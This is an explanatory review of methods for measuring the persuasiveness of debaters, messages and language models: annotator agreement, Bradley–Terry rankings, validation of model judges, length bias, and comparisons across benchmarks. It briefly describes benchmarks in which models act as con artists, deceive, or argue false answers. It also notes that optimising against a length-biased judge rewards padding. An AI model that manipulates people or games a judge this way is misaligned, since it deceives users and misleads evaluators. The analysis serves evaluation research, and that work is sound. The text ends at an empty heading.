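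The researchers compared all 231 possible pairings of 22 debaters. For each pairing, they chose six pairs of four-turn excerpts in which the two debaters argued for the same political side in different debates. Seven online workers read each pair of excerpts and said which debater was more persuasive, or that they were equal. This gave 42 judgements per pairing and 9,702 in total. Agreement among the workers was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.188.

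The researchers turned these judgements into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater a strength, θ, and assumes that

probability that readers prefer A to B = e^θA ÷ (e^θA + e^θB)

The method finds the strengths that best fit all the choices. If readers prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If they also prefer B to C 60 per cent of the time, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that they will prefer A to C at 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent of the time. Each judgement about A and B therefore helps to rank C.

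The Bradley–Terry model gives each debater a single strength score, so it can't represent cases where readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or where A is strong on healthcare but weak on immigration.

Scores can be fairly precise even with an alpha of 0.188. Treating alpha as the reliability of one judgement and ignoring ties gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points for the share of readers who prefer one debater in a single pairing. Each debater has 21 opponents, so the standard error of a debater's overall share is only about 2.5 points. Individual tastes should also average out well, because 3,234 people each made only three comparisons.

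The scores are less certain as measures of the debaters' general ability. The 126 excerpts that represent each student come from only about five or six debates. If one of those debates went badly, more readers would measure its effect on the score more precisely but would not remove it.

All nine model debaters ranked above all 13 students. On a scale from 0 for the weakest debater to 1 for the strongest, the models averaged 0.87 and the students 0.43.

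### Testing the claim of stability

The researchers describe the ranking as "remarkably stable" because political, age and gender groups largely reproduced it. They built a separate ranking from each group's answers and compared it with the overall ranking. The last column below converts their published distances into numbers of pairings:

| Group | Share of all answers | Alpha with overall ranking | Pairings in opposite order, out of 231 |
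|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 58% | 0.991 | 6 |
| Left-leaning | 49% | 0.990 | 7 |
| Centre-leaning | 37% | 0.988 | 8 |
| Men | 42% | 0.980 | 11 |
| Aged 61 to 70 | 8% | 0.934 | 24 |
| Right-leaning | 14% | 0.922 | 25 |
| Aged 70 and over | 2% | 0.776 | 51 |

Each group's answers are part of the overall ranking, so these comparisons are not independent. Left-leaning readers, for example, supplied about half of the answers. Even if the answers were pure noise, scores from half of them would correlate at about 0.71 with scores from all of them. Comparing left-leaning readers with everyone else would avoid the overlap.

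The difference between models and students also raises the figures. Suppose a group placed every model above every student but ordered the models, and the students, at random. Its ranking would have an average alpha of 0.73 with the overall ranking and would reverse 57 pairings. The readers aged 70 and over did only slightly better.

Neither problem explains all of the agreement. There are 114 pairings of two models or two students, and a random order would reverse about half of them. The right-leaning readers' ranking reversed at most 25, or 22 per cent, of the pairs in the overall ranking, even though these readers supplied only 14 per cent of the answers and so had little influence on it. Different groups of readers therefore seem to agree on much of the order among the models and among the students, as well as preferring the models.

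The oldest readers' ranking may agree less with the overall ranking because the group is small. The 58 people aged 70 and over gave 174 answers, so each debater appeared in about 16 of them. With so few answers, a debater's share of wins has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The paper suggests that older readers apply different criteria, though it also warns that small groups give unstable rankings. Drawing many random sets of 58 readers of all ages would test whether group size could explain the lower agreement. If their rankings also had an alpha of about 0.78 with the overall ranking, age would not be needed to explain the difference.

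The researchers report no confidence intervals for the debaters' strengths. They note instead that they have more than n ln n comparisons, a theoretical guide to how many are enough to recover a ranking of n competitors. For 22 debaters, n ln n is 68, or about six comparisons each. Six comparisons are too few to separate two similar debaters, since at least five of six coin tosses land the same way about 22 per cent of the time.

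Confidence intervals matter most when systems have similar strengths. GPT-4o and Grok 3, each working as a team with stored examples, came first and second with strengths of 1.000 and 0.988. Resampling whole debates and readers would show how often the two change places. It would probably confirm that readers preferred most of the models to most of the students, but it might not identify a winner.

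### When the top two are nearly tied

Even a very large number of votes may not settle first place. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own questions. They searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model came first in a Bradley–Terry ranking, and found that removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough.

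In both votes, the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, lost to models that ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect in the Bradley–Terry model. A loss pulls down a model's estimated strength almost twice as hard when it had a 95 per cent chance of winning as when the contest was even.

The researchers deliberately chose the most damaging votes to remove, and losing two votes at random would almost never change the winner. Their result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. This sensitivity doesn't depend on people's conflicting tastes, since removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games also changed the top team in a Bradley–Terry ranking. On MT-bench, which has 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, changing the winner required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. A benchmark can avoid false precision by reporting nearly tied systems as tied.

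### Readers' choices and formal debate rules

PERSUASIO also ranked the debaters by who won under the platform's rules. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Debates without a result after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person took part, counted as draws.

This ranking was quite different from the readers'. Alpha between the two was 0.410, and they ordered 88 of the 231 pairs in opposite ways. The readers' favourite, the GPT-4o team with stored examples, came 13th under the rules, while a student whom readers ranked last came tenth. Students took five of the top ten places, including first. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* presents this as evidence of a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing logically.

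The main weakness of this conclusion is that a model lost only if it judged that it had conceded or withdrawn its own claim. A model that refused to concede could therefore rank above one that admitted when its opponent had a good point. The researchers acknowledge that a neutral judge might give different results. When people took part, GPT-4o classified their sentences as claims, concessions and other moves. In a test of this task, its macro F1 was only about 0.6, although most of its mistakes came from confusing two kinds of question.

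The rules-based ranking is also likely to be noisy. Each student had only five or six debates, so an average student's share of wins would have a standard error of at least 20 percentage points. Noise in either ranking lowers the agreement between them, so the underlying relationship could be much closer than an alpha of 0.410 suggests. Two unrelated rankings of 22 debaters would reach that figure only about 3 per cent of the time, so the two rankings are probably related, but these data can't show how closely.

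A better test would have independent judges decide the winners of many more debates. The researchers could then estimate how reliable each ranking is and check whether noise explains the difference.

### More items or more annotators

A research team that can afford 600 ratings of a model could collect one for each of 600 arguments or 100 for each of six. With the variances from the earlier example and new annotators for each argument, the standard errors would be:

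| Arguments | Annotators per argument | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 0.046 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.054 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.076 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.208 |

Ranking models by their average score works better with more arguments than with more ratings per argument. The total number of ratings determines the error from annotators, while adding arguments reduces the error from differences between arguments.

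Riley and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated repeated studies using their translation ratings. Rankings were consistently more stable when one translator rated each document than when two translators rated each of half as many documents. Having the same translator judge every system's version of a document also helped, because strict translators and difficult documents then affected all systems equally. For English–German, this roughly doubled the chance that a repeated study would confirm every significant difference found in the first.

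The calculation changes if new items are expensive. A 30-minute debate costs far more than one reader's opinion of an excerpt. The standard error for a given total cost is lowest when

annotators per item = √((V_annotators ÷ V_items) × (cost of an item ÷ cost of a rating))

With a variance ratio of four, the best number of ratings per item is two if an item costs as much as a rating, and six if an item costs nine times as much.

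When a benchmark tests how well models predict people's range of answers, it is better to spend a fixed budget on more annotators per item than on more items. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons between a model that matched people's ratings and a slightly worse one. When they measured the distance between each model's average answer and people's average answer on every item, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make the better model easier to identify for the same budget. Adding items worked better when they only counted the items on which each model came closer.

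Distance from people's average is hard to measure when that average is noisy. If V_annotators is 1, the average's typical error is almost 0.6 points with three annotators and 0.1 with 100.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, ran similar simulations for labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They looked for the smallest number of human answers that would reveal a significant difference between the models. One measure was accuracy against the majority label, and another was how closely each model reproduced the full spread of people's answers:

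| Simulated data | Answers needed for accuracy | Per item | Answers needed for the full spread | Per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

Extra answers did little to help accuracy distinguish between models, because a slightly worse model often picks the same winner as a better one. If 70 per cent of readers prefer an argument, a model that predicts 70 per cent and one that predicts 60 per cent both pick the right winner, so telling them apart requires a measure that uses the percentages.

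The designs with the most answers per item would be unwise for a real benchmark. With a budget of 1,000 answers, collecting 120 per item leaves only eight items, and the other two rows leave six or seven. So few items work in the simulation because every item comes from the same statistical distribution and the worse model has the same rate of added noise on all of them. Real models may be persuasive about taxes and weak on immigration, and eight arguments can't cover many topics. The simulations also increased the responses from models along with those from people, so some of the benefit came from measuring the models more precisely.

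In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of this research, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend using more items to test majority-vote accuracy, and often more than ten raters per item to test the range of opinion. For persuasiveness, it would be safer to have ten or more readers judge each of many arguments than to have 100 judge a few.

These simulations assumed that every answer was independent, but most annotators judge many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis for toxic comments while keeping together the answers of people who had labelled the same batch of 20. The number of answers needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. A team planning a persuasion benchmark therefore has to decide how many people to recruit, as well as how many arguments to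 collect and how many ratings each should get.

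## Comparing language-model judges with people who disagree

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers now have a language model judge arguments instead. To check the model, they usually have people label a sample of the same items and measure how often it matches them. They need to compare that rate with how often an individual person matches the majority. A model that matches the majority 70 per cent of the time does poorly if a typical person does so 90 per cent of the time, but well if a typical person does so only 60 per cent of the time.

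*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compared six models with human annotators on ten datasets. In one dataset, annotators chose among 16 ways in which two words might be related, and two annotators agreed only 33 per cent of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority on 38 per cent of the items, yet it passed the paper's test for whether a model can replace a human annotator. In another dataset, experts compared chatbot conversations and agreed with one another 66 per cent of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68 per cent of those items but failed the test.

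### 72 per cent against 56 per cent

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 5,000 arguments for a ban on single-use plastics. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, judged 50,000 pairs of them, and the researchers turned its choices into a Bradley–Terry ranking. To see whether people agreed with this judge, they selected 50 pairs and asked online participants in the United States to choose the more persuasive argument in ten pairs each. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks, 288 remained, so each pair had about 58 human judgements.

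Two participants agreed 56.0 per cent of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118. The model matched the majority on 72.0 per cent of pairs, which the paper describes as "substantially above the human pairwise baseline". But the model was compared with a group of 58, while each participant was compared with one other person. A person would also match the group's majority more often than they would match another individual.

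If every pair had divided people in the same proportion, agreement of 56 per cent would imply a split of about 67 to 33, by the earlier formula for pairwise agreement. One person would then match the majority 67 per cent of the time. Real splits vary from pair to pair, which lowers the figure. Bamberger and colleagues report 65.2 per cent in an appendix. That figure includes each person's own vote in the majority. Someone from outside the panel would match the majority roughly 64 per cent of the time, so the model's lead is about 8 percentage points instead of 16.

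Even that lead could be luck. The model matched the majority on 36 of 50 pairs, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 58 to 83 per cent. A person who matches the majority 64 per cent of the time on average would match it on at least 36 of 50 pairs about one time in seven. Recruiting more participants would settle which argument in each pair is more popular, but the test would still have only 50 pairs.

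The researchers also grouped the pairs by how far apart the model had ranked the two arguments. If a larger gap meant a stronger human preference, participants should have agreed more often on the widely separated pairs. They agreed 58 per cent of the time on both the closest and the most widely separated pairs, and 52 per cent of the time on those in between. These results do not suggest that a larger gap means a stronger preference, though the evidence is weak because each group had only 16 or 17 pairs.

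### The alternative annotator test

The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues devised, gives the model and each person the same task of matching everyone else. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. For each item that person labelled, find the share of the other annotators who gave the same answer as the person, and the share who gave the same answer as the model.
2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's. This is the model's advantage probability. Count also how often the person's share is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
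3. Test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running many tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose six of ten people prefer argument A and the model also picks A. If the person left out preferred A, the model ties. If that person preferred B, the model wins, because most of the other nine chose A. A model that always gives the majority's answer therefore never loses, so its advantage probability is 1.

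Bamberger and colleagues report an average advantage probability of 0.841. They did not use the pass rule because each participant had judged only ten pairs, too few for a separate statistical test on each person. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least 30 items, so the plastics study doesn't show that GPT-5-mini passed the test.

The figure of 0.841 sounds high partly because ties count in the model's favour. With two options, the model loses only if its choice differs from that of the person left out and most of the others agree with that person. A coin toss would differ from the person's choice half the time, and most of the others agree with the person about 64 per cent of the time, so the coin toss would lose 32 per cent of comparisons and score 0.68. Another participant would disagree with the person 44 per cent of the time and be in the minority in half of those cases, for a score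 of 0.78.

| Judge | Matches one participant | Matches the majority | Advantage probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.68 (calculated) |
| Another participant | 56% | about 64% | 0.78 (calculated) |
| GPT-5-mini | about 61% (calculated) | 72% | 0.841 (measured) |
| Always the popular choice | 65% | 100% | 1 |

The model's figure of about 61 per cent follows from the other results. It lost 15.9 per cent of comparisons, all of them on the 28 per cent of pairs where it differed from the majority. On those pairs, about 57 per cent of people (15.9 ÷ 28) must have held the majority view, so the model mostly differed from the majority where people were almost evenly divided. The 61 per cent is the fair figure to compare with the 56 per cent agreement between two people, so GPT-5-mini seems to have been a slightly better guide to these participants' choices than another participant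 would have been.

### When people barely agree

Passing the test means less when human annotators agree less. On the plastics data, a coin toss would do at least as well as a participant in 68 per cent of comparisons, and the participant would do at least as well as the coin in 82 per cent. The difference of 0.14 is smaller than the allowance of 0.15 for skilled annotators, so a coin toss would have passed if skilled annotators had disagreed this much about enough pairs. It would fail with the allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers. Calderon and colleagues warn that a model may pass because it is compared with weak annotators. They advise researchers to report human agreement and, when it is low, to use a smaller allowance and more items.

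In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted the test for studies like this one, in which each person labels only a few items. Their version repeatedly draws three human answers per item, replaces one with the model's answer and recalculates alpha. The model passes if it is clear that alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − alpha). They recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when alpha was above 0.1 but sometimes passed below that level.

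The plastics study, with an alpha of 0.118, falls in between. Replacing one answer in three with a coin toss would lower alpha by 0.079, to about 0.04. That is less than the permitted loss of 0.1 × (1 − 0.118), or 0.088, so the coin toss would pass with enough pairs. GPT-5-mini probably did better than a coin toss, but at this level of agreement a pass alone could not show that.

Disputed items can also inflate a model's apparent agreement with people in simpler comparisons, because when two people disagree on a yes/no question, any answer the model gives matches one of them. *Beyond correlation* (2024) points out that even random answers can therefore seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other, and attributes much of the apparent match between model judges and human majorities to noisy labels.

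Higher human agreement doesn't guarantee a better result for the model. Omar and colleagues tested 20 datasets, one of which concerned persuasion. Human alpha on that dataset was 0.31, and none of the 11 models they tried on it passed. When a model's answer replaced one human answer in three, alpha fell to between 0.01 and 0.18. Random answers would have left it at about 0.10, and Google's three Gemini models scored lower than that. These three may have used the labels in very different proportions from people, which lowers alpha even if a model ranks the items sensibly. Still, people shared some view of these items that the models failed to reproduce.

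A model can also match the pooled answers while missing a group's views. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed the test when compared with all the annotators together. When the researchers repeated it within each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

### Models that agree with one another

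Chen and colleagues tested eight models on forum discussions in which posters state whether a reply changed their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. They showed the models each reply separately and had them answer, in the role of the poster, whether it had changed the poster's view. The models were right 54 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Kappa between a model and the posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, while kappa between two models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55.

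The researchers infer that the models share a way of judging that differs from people's. That may be true, but agreement between models is not equivalent to agreement between models and posters. Each human label is one poster's reaction to a reply, shaped by a history and values that the models could not see. The labels also count a reply as unsuccessful if it changed the poster's mind only after further discussion. Both problems lower agreement between models and posters without lowering agreement between models. No second person judged the same replies, so the study did not measure how well other people would have done. If other readers agreed with the posters only as much as the plastics participants agreed with one another, the best model would have done better than those readers.

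Better evidence comes from differences in what persuaded the models and the posters. Replies that used words absent from the original post were more likely to persuade posters but less likely to persuade models. Purely emotional replies persuaded posters 42 per cent of the time and models 24 per cent of the time on average, but there were only about 60 such replies.

Most of the models were consistent when they judged the same replies three times, with a Fleiss's kappa between 0.74 and 0.90 for seven of them and 0.44 for the eighth. But the verdicts could change with the wording of the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite repeated its verdict at least 96 per cent of the time when it played the poster. When the researchers asked it to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, its verdict matched the earlier one for only 41 per cent of replies. It accepted too many weak replies as the poster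 and rejected too many strong ones as the observer. Either set of verdicts would have seemed dependable from the repeated runs alone.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues reported similar consistency in 2024, using models that are now long out of date. They ran GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 three times on the Dagstuhl debate posts and treated each run as a separate annotator. Overall alpha for the models ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the model and the instructions, compared with 0.40 for the three experts and 0.37 for the students. They concluded that models could give more consistent labels than people. But three runs of one model are more like one person answering three times than like three people, and the researchers acknowledge they had not shown that runs can stand in for different annotators.

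They also found that adding PaLM 2's answers to the experts' could raise agreement:

| PaLM 2 runs added to three experts | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.50 |

Repeated runs of the same model explain the rise in agreement more simply than the paper's interpretation, which is that the model is a valuable addition to a panel. Alpha for a group is roughly the average over all its pairs of annotators, and with five runs, ten of the 28 pairs compare the model with itself. Every value in the table fits if the experts agreed with one another at 0.40, the model agreed with the experts at 0.34, and its runs agreed with each other at 0.77. Adding runs therefore raised the average even though the model agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another.

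Consistency is no evidence of accuracy, because a judge that always picks the first argument it reads will never contradict itself while the order stays the same, and will be right half the time if the order is random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a model judge agreed with itself on 86 per cent of repeated trials, while different judges agreed with each other on 76 per cent. Averaging repeated answers reduces random variation but doesn't remove a preference for the first position. Showing each pair in both orders exposes that preference, and using a second model exposes habits that the two models don't share.

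### What model judges can do well

The strongest practical argument for model judges is scale. Bamberger and colleagues paid participants four dollars, before bonuses, for ten usable comparisons. At that price, one human opinion on each of the 50,000 pairs would have cost $20,000, and the study needed similar rankings for four other topics. By a rough estimate, GPT-5-mini matched the majority about as often as a vote among three to five participants would have. Fatigue doesn't affect its judgments, and other researchers can rerun the same comparisons.

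Models also do well on many tasks when researchers test them fairly. Omar and colleagues ran their test on 201 combinations of a model and a dataset. Of these, 95 passed with the best instructions for each model, and 71 passed with the standard instructions. In 49 of those 71, the model's answers raised agreement above the human level. The rise can't come from copies of the model agreeing with each other, because the method replaces one human answer with one model answer. A model may be closer to the common view than a typical annotator is.

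One of their datasets, in which people named the object in a photograph, also had correct answers. Nine combinations of model and instructions were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when people mostly agree and a right answer exists. Persuasiveness labels usually meet neither condition, so a model's success at naming objects doesn't justify trusting it to judge arguments without a separate check.

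### When people and models share a bias

Omar and colleagues point out that their test cannot detect errors that a model shares with the annotators. In persuasion research, the most likely such error is length bias. Bamberger and colleagues tried to predict their model judges' rankings of arguments on five topics. When the arguments kept nearly the exact wording of the writing model's notes, the number of characters alone explained 48 to 63 per cent of the variation in the rankings. When the writing model could rephrase the notes, length explained 20 to 42 per cent. The judges came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the effect was not limited to one company's model.

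Longer arguments may really persuade more people. In the forum study, longer replies were more likely to change both posters' views and the models' verdicts. But if people and models also reward padding, a model judge will still match the majority, do well in the alternative annotator test and agree with other models. A developer who used this judge to improve a persuasive model would get longer arguments and a higher score.

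The 50 validation pairs in the plastics study could not rule out a bias toward longer arguments, because the researchers selected them by the gap in the model's ranking and not by length. Always picking the longer argument might have matched the majority nearly as often as GPT-5-mini did, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. Researchers can test for the bias directly by padding some arguments with repetition and checking whether the judge's preference changes.

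Bamberger and colleagues did control for length in another comparison. They used their findings to write new arguments and compared these with randomly planned ones that differed in length by no more than five characters. The new arguments won 79 per cent of the comparisons, so length cannot explain that result. But GPT-5-mini was again the judge, no human readers took part, and the new arguments followed plans that the researchers had chosen by studying the model's earlier preferences. The result therefore shows that they had learned to write arguments that this model prefers.

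## Tests against changed minds and against other benchmarks

When annotators and model judges both score padded texts too highly, comparing their scores cannot reveal the error. Researchers can also check whether texts with high persuasiveness scores change more minds, and whether different benchmarks rank the same persuaders in the same order.

### Do highly rated messages work better?

Health campaigns often choose between draft advertisements by asking members of the intended audience how persuasive each one is. An advertisement's average rating is its perceived effectiveness. *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* distinguishes this from actual effectiveness, which is a message's effect on attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

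In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed studies that had measured both how persuasive people rated competing messages and how much effect the messages had. In 151 comparisons of two messages, the one with the higher rating also had the larger effect 58 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. O'Keefe also calculated the rank correlation between ratings and effects within each study, which averaged −0.05 across 35 studies.

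Measurement error could hide some of the ratings' value, because experiments don't always identify the better message. If the worse message appeared to win in 30 per cent of comparisons, even perfect ratings would match the measured winner only 70 per cent of the time. Ratings that were right 70 per cent of the time would match it 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Ratings could therefore still be useful despite O'Keefe's figure, but the figure gives campaigns little reason to rely on them.

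Defenders of perceived effectiveness cite studies that compare people's ratings of messages with the messages' apparent effects on them. In 2007, Dillard, Weber and Vail averaged 40 correlations between the two and got 0.41. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* argues that high ratings lead to persuasion rather than the reverse, which would make ratings valid indicators of persuasion. Two of its datasets, with about 200 people each, recorded ratings and effects at the same time, so they are weak evidence about which came first.

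O'Keefe later objected that these correlations compare people, while a campaign needs to compare messages. An example with two arguments, each read by one receptive and one resistant person, shows the difference:

| Argument | Reader | Rating out of 7 | Opinion change out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Receptive | 6 | 10 |
| A | Resistant | 3 | 2 |
| B | Receptive | 5 | 14 |
| B | Resistant | 2 | 6 |

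Across the four readers, ratings and opinion change correlate at 0.71. But argument A has the higher average rating (4.5 against 3.5), even though argument B changes opinions more (10 points against 6). O'Keefe's 2018 review treated correlations across people as evidence about messages, a mistake O'Keefe later corrected.

People's ratings of persuasiveness may partly reflect how ready they already are to change. A smoker who has set a date to quit may find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, while a committed smoker dismisses it. If only the first smoker then quits, the ratings will have predicted who quit even if the advertisement influenced neither of them.

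*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a set of experiments from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, shows how a pretest can mislead. Participants rated many short messages about precautions, and several scored significantly higher than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages by measuring people's intentions. All four did better than no message, but none consistently did better than a standard public health message. An appeal to reciprocity seemed to work in one study but failed in a nearly identical one about two weeks later.

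### What political professionals can predict

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested whether professional experience helps people predict persuasion. They collected 172 real political messages on 21 issues and measured their effects in a survey experiment. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to see either messages on three issues or no messages, then asked for their opinions. One message supported legal marijuana by citing a poll in which 66 per cent of Americans favoured it.

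The researchers then had 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public predict the messages' effects. Of the practitioners, 91 per cent had worked directly on messaging. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public expected larger effects than the experiment found, but once the researchers adjusted for this, practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate than the public. Experience and expertise on an issue made little difference to accuracy.

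The measured effects were noisy too. The experiment produced 67,215 answers, or at most about 390 per message, so each message's average had a standard error of at least 0.05 standard deviations of opinion before any statistical adjustment. If the messages' true effects varied by about that much, half of the measured variation would be noise, and even a perfect forecaster's expected correlation with the results would be no higher than 0.7. Noise would make everyone look less accurate, but it would not explain why practitioners did no better than the public.

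Experts did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 people forecast how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' attitudes and behaviour. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, and the forecasts correlated with the measured effects, though all groups overestimated them. Because the study used only seven messages, it is weaker evidence about expertise than Broockman and colleagues' study, which used 172.

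Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, reports from an interview with Broockman that the practitioners also disagreed with one another, so their average prediction could be better than their individual ones. Suppose one practitioner's predictions correlate at 0.10 with the messages' true effects, enough to pick the better of two messages 53 per cent of the time, and at 0.05 with another practitioner's predictions. The average of 130 practitioners, roughly the number of predictions per message in the study, would correlate at 0.42 with the true effects and pick the better message 64 per cent of the time. With unlimited practitioners, those figures would rise only to 0.45 and 65 per cent. The average would then perfectly measure what practitioners expect to work, and the remaining errors would be ones they share.

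### Ratings and opinion change in the same conversations

Two recent experiments with chatbots recorded both measures. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people in the UK discussed a topic such as space exploration with OpenAI's GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers told the model which side to take and whether to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Participants answered four questions about the topic before and after the conversation, and rated how persuasive the model was.

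People rated the model higher when it agreed with them, but their opinions moved further towards its position when it disagreed. The higher ratings fit O'Keefe's suggestion that ratings partly reflect what readers already think.

The second finding may partly reflect regression to the mean. Someone whose first answers happen to be unusually favourable will tend to give less favourable answers the second time, which would count as movement towards a critical model. If the four-question score has a reliability of 0.85, people will on average move 15 per cent of the way back to the mean without any persuasion. The reported relationships between starting opinion and movement, 0.19 for one side of the debate and 0.10 for the other, are about that size. A control group that discussed something else would have shown how much movement to expect by chance.

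The study also allows one comparison between persuaders, the kind benchmarks make. The extroverted and introverted versions were nearly tied on both measures, with average ratings of 3.63 and 3.58 out of 5 and opinion changes of 0.198 and 0.200 points.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a chatbot that used GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. One version received data on the user's heart rate and pupil size and adapted its tone. Each of 24 participants had four conversations, the first two without knowing about the sensors. In those two, the adaptive version scored 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the other scored 2.33. Across all four conversations, the adaptive version moved opinions 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale.

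After the researchers disclosed the sensing, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but they found no clear evidence that the difference in opinion change had shrunk. The two measures may have diverged, but 24 people are too few to tell. Disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness could also explain the lower ratings.

### From changed opinions to actions

Opinion change may be a reasonable guide to which of two messages will change behaviour more. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* describes another review by O'Keefe, of 317 studies that each compared two messages. The message with the larger effect on attitudes also had the larger effect on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons (82 per cent). The same was true of intentions and behaviour in 102 of 109 comparisons (94 per cent). Both rates are much higher than the 58 per cent for perceived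 effectiveness, though the reviews covered different sets of studies.

Conversations with AI have given a different result. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had language models try to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But effects on support for the petition barely correlated with effects on signing (0.05 across the 15 combinations and 0.18 across the eight strategies).

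In the second experiment, the strategy of supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

With so few conditions, the correlations have wide 95 per cent confidence intervals (approximately −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79), so neither experiment rules out a moderate relationship. However, a mismatch between attitudes and signing is plausible because a conversation can lead supporters to act without changing their opinion. The researchers found that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did.

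### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

Researchers can also compare benchmarks with one another, since two tests of the same ability should rank the same models similarly. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, October 2026) reports on nine published persuasion tests run on fifteen language models, from Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

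All nine tests are automated. In seven of them, another language model plays the person to be persuaded. The researchers class the first five tests in the table as rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and the other four as manipulation, which works covertly, for example by deception:

| Test | The model's task | Source of the score | Split-half reliability | Correlation with general capability |
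|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | That person's stated intentions | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | Simulated person's change of view | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify preferring one argument to another | Model judge | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Benign Request | Overcome resistance to a harmless request | Model judge | 0.90 | 0.50 |
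| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | Program trained on human judgements | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| False Claim | Argue for a false answer | Simulated person's answer | 0.98 | −0.57 |
| MakeMePay | Act as a con artist and obtain money | Amount donated | 0.97 | −0.04 |
| MakeMeSay | Get someone to say a secret word unawares | Whether the trick worked | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a debate | Other debaters' answers | 0.74 | Not reported |

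Dementaviciute and colleagues estimated each test's reliability by repeatedly splitting its items into two halves and comparing the models' scores. Eight tests had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. Mislead Debate was less reliable, apparently because a limit on message length cut off some models' arguments, and the researchers left it out of most of the analysis.

The eight reliable tests produced different rankings of which models were most persuasive. The rank correlation between two tests averaged 0.25 and never exceeded 0.73. Across all nine tests, seven models came first at least once. Spearman's correction for measurement error raised the average correlation only to 0.29. Measurement error therefore can't explain this mismatch, at least across the full range of models, though it could explain much of the mismatch between PERSUASIO's two rankings.

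### Why the rankings differ

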